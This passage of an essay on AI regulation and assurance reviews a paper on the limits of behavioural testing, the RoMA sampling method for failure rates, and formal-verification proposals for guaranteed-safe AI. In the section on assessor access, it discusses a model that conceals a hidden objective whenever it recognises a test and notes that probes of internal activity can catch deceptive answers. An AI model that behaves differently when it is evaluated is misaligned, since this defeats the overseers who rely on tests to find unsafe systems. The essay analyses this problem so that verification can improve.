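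Article 12 requires none of this. Adding it to the logging standard would take little effort and would make logs much more useful in disputes.

### Do assessors have enough access?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that AI laws require proof of things that outside evaluators cannot check. The position paper, published in May, is mainly about the most advanced general-purpose models. It compares 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, including two parts of the AI Act.

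For each of the 21, Seth and Sankarapu judged how much access to a model an evaluator would need to check the evidence. Their scale goes from seeing only the model's outputs, to reading documents about the model, to partial access to its inner workings, to full access, with state inspection as a final category. They then compared the access needed with what AI companies routinely give four evaluators, including the UK's AI Security Institute.

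None of the 21 entries got the top rating throughout. Singapore's testing scheme, AI Verify, came closest, because it mostly makes narrow claims that evaluators can test from outside. Sixteen got the middle rating, meaning evaluators could check some claims, or could with better access. Three got the lowest: California's law on frontier AI, SB 53; its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047; and the AI Act's rules on human oversight, provider duties and conformity assessment. The remaining entry, a United Nations resolution, has no rating.

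The argument is strongest for claims that something is absent, such as a company's claim that its model has no hidden objective. A model that hides its objective whenever it recognises a test will produce the same results as a model that has none, so even a very large number of such tests cannot distinguish the two. Seth and Sankarapu propose that evaluators also examine the model's internal activity. In one earlier experiment, simple classifiers using this activity caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Seth and Sankarapu concede that such methods could prove as fragile as the tests they are meant to support.

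They also criticise Article 14, which requires that a system's overseers be able to "correctly interpret" its output. The Act does not define how faithful an explanation has to be, so a heatmap could satisfy the wording even if it revealed little about the model. Verma and colleagues also note that the Act does not specify a technique for explainability.

The ratings are less convincing. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts, and those four did not include the part of the AI Act with the lowest rating. Their text mentions four entries with the lowest rating, but their table shows three. They acknowledge that the ratings depend partly on their own view of what evaluators should be able to obtain.

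The lowest rating is also a poor guide to medical devices. It reflects the access that evaluators of general-purpose models get through voluntary agreements, whereas a notified body has a legal right to the data and, as a last resort, to the model. A retina classifier is unlikely to have a hidden objective, and most claims about it, such as its sensitivity, can be measured. Seth and Sankarapu accept that ordinary tests are often adequate for such claims. They say that such evidence works in aviation and medicine partly because engineers understand how those products fail and the conditions they operate in. It is reasonable to assume that understanding for an infusion pump's motor, but more doubtful for a network that reads photographs from an unfamiliar camera.

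### Certifying an opaque system by sampling

Levy and Perl propose that regulators publicly decide how often a system may fail and which variations in its input it must tolerate. The company would then estimate the failure rate by sampling, which doesn't require access to the model's inner workings.

The sampling method, called RoMA, starts with an input that the network gets right, such as a photograph of a pedestrian. It makes many slightly altered copies and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each one. If these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the chance of a failure is

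1 − Φ((threshold − average score) ÷ standard deviation)

Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. If scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a score above 0.50 counts as a failure, the threshold is six standard deviations above the average. The formula then gives a failure rate of about one in a billion.

A few thousand altered copies would be enough to calculate this, but none of them would come close to failing. The result depends on the bell curve holding far beyond the observed scores. RoMA tests whether the scores fit the curve and can rescale them if they do not, but a few thousand scores cannot show what happens once in a billion cases. Levy and Perl acknowledge that if sampling misses a narrow but catastrophic fault, the method will certify an unsafe system.

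RoMA's estimates for small ACAS Xu networks reportedly came within 1% of exact results and took less than 16 minutes instead of hours. That accuracy is good for estimating a failure rate of 5%, but almost useless for estimating a rate of one in a billion.

To cover more than one photograph, a second method, gRoMA, repeats the procedure on many inputs and averages the results. Levy and Perl then add up the risk from different conditions:

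total risk ≈ ω₁P₁ + ω₂P₂ + … ≤ δ

Each P is the chance of failure in one condition, each ω is how often the condition occurs, and δ is the permitted failure rate. Take a car's emergency braking camera, with invented figures:

| Condition | How often it occurs | Chance of failure | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00005 |
| Scratched lens | 1% | 1 in 100 | 0.0001 |
| Ordinary sensor noise | Always | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 |

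The total is 0.00025, or one failure in 4,000. A regulator can see that a better lens would help more than better protection against glare. But the sum leaves out the combined effect of sun shining through a scratched lens, which may be worse than both problems separately.

Levy and Perl use an emergency braking system as their example and borrow aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours, but they report no measurements. They also compare this hourly target directly with a failure rate per image, although a camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour.

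The averaging step brings back the problem of rare failures. Hoeffding's inequality, which EASA's error bounds also rely on, gives the number of independent inputs needed for a chosen margin of error and confidence:

n = ln(1 ÷ (1 − confidence)) ÷ (2 × margin²)

A margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence requires about 23,000 inputs. A margin of one in a billion requires about 2.3 billion billion, which would take about 73,000 years at a million inputs a second.

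The method is therefore practical only where people can accept fairly frequent failures. Many medical tests meet that condition, but the certificate would measure the wrong thing for them, because it starts from inputs that the network already gets right and estimates how often small changes would change the answer. It would leave out the 25 patients with retinopathy whom IDx-DR missed, although a clinical trial counts them as errors.

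The proposal's best feature is its public threshold. The AI Act lets each provider choose its own threshold, so two companies could sell the same kind of device with different permitted failure rates. A common threshold would make their results comparable, whichever method they used.

### Requiring proof from advanced AI

Other researchers think sampling can never be enough for very capable AI. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that people should run such systems only with a mathematical proof that they meet safety requirements, because no system, however intelligent, can do what a valid proof has shown to be impossible.

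In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out a more detailed version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts, which a more ambitious version of the dosing device can illustrate:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of the surroundings, such as how the drug builds up in a patient's blood and how quickly the body removes it.
- **Safety specification:** a statement of what must not happen, for example that the level in the blood never exceeds a toxic limit.
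- **Verifier:** a program that checks a proof that the device meets the specification in the world model, or that the probability of a violation is below some figure.

Engineers can let a powerful AI write a small dosing program together with a proof, and run the program only if a simple checker accepts the proof. They then don't have to verify the AI itself, which would run into the limits on verifying large networks. This also avoids part of the problem that Seth and Sankarapu describe, because a hidden objective in the AI does not matter if no unsafe program can pass the check.

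The main objection is that the world may not match its formal description. Littlewood and Strigini raised this about ordinary software, and Andrew Dickson applied it to advanced AI in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that the threats people worry about most involve systems far too complicated to model well enough. For example, nobody can calculate from first principles what a new drug will do in a human body, so companies run trials.

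Supporters reply that a world model can be cautious instead of exact. It could assume that a patient clears the drug more slowly than any patient on record, and a monitor could stop the device if blood tests contradict the model. This works well for drug levels, which doctors can measure and which change in fairly well-known ways. It would not work for judging whether an AI-written scientific article could help someone make a weapon.

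Critics also doubt that anyone can write the specification. A toxic-dose limit is a reasonable start for the dosing device, but an assistant that talks to patients can do harm by, for example, persuading someone to stop taking a medicine, and "do not give harmful advice" has no agreed mathematical meaning. The supporters' best answer is to begin with narrow uses that engineers already know how to specify, which is sensible but leaves out most of what people use general-purpose AI for.

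Cost is becoming a weaker objection to formal verification as AI models learn to write proofs, but this does not make the world easier to describe. A company could soon be able to produce a flawless proof about a dosing program within days. It would still need patients, blood tests and time to find out whether its model of the body was right.
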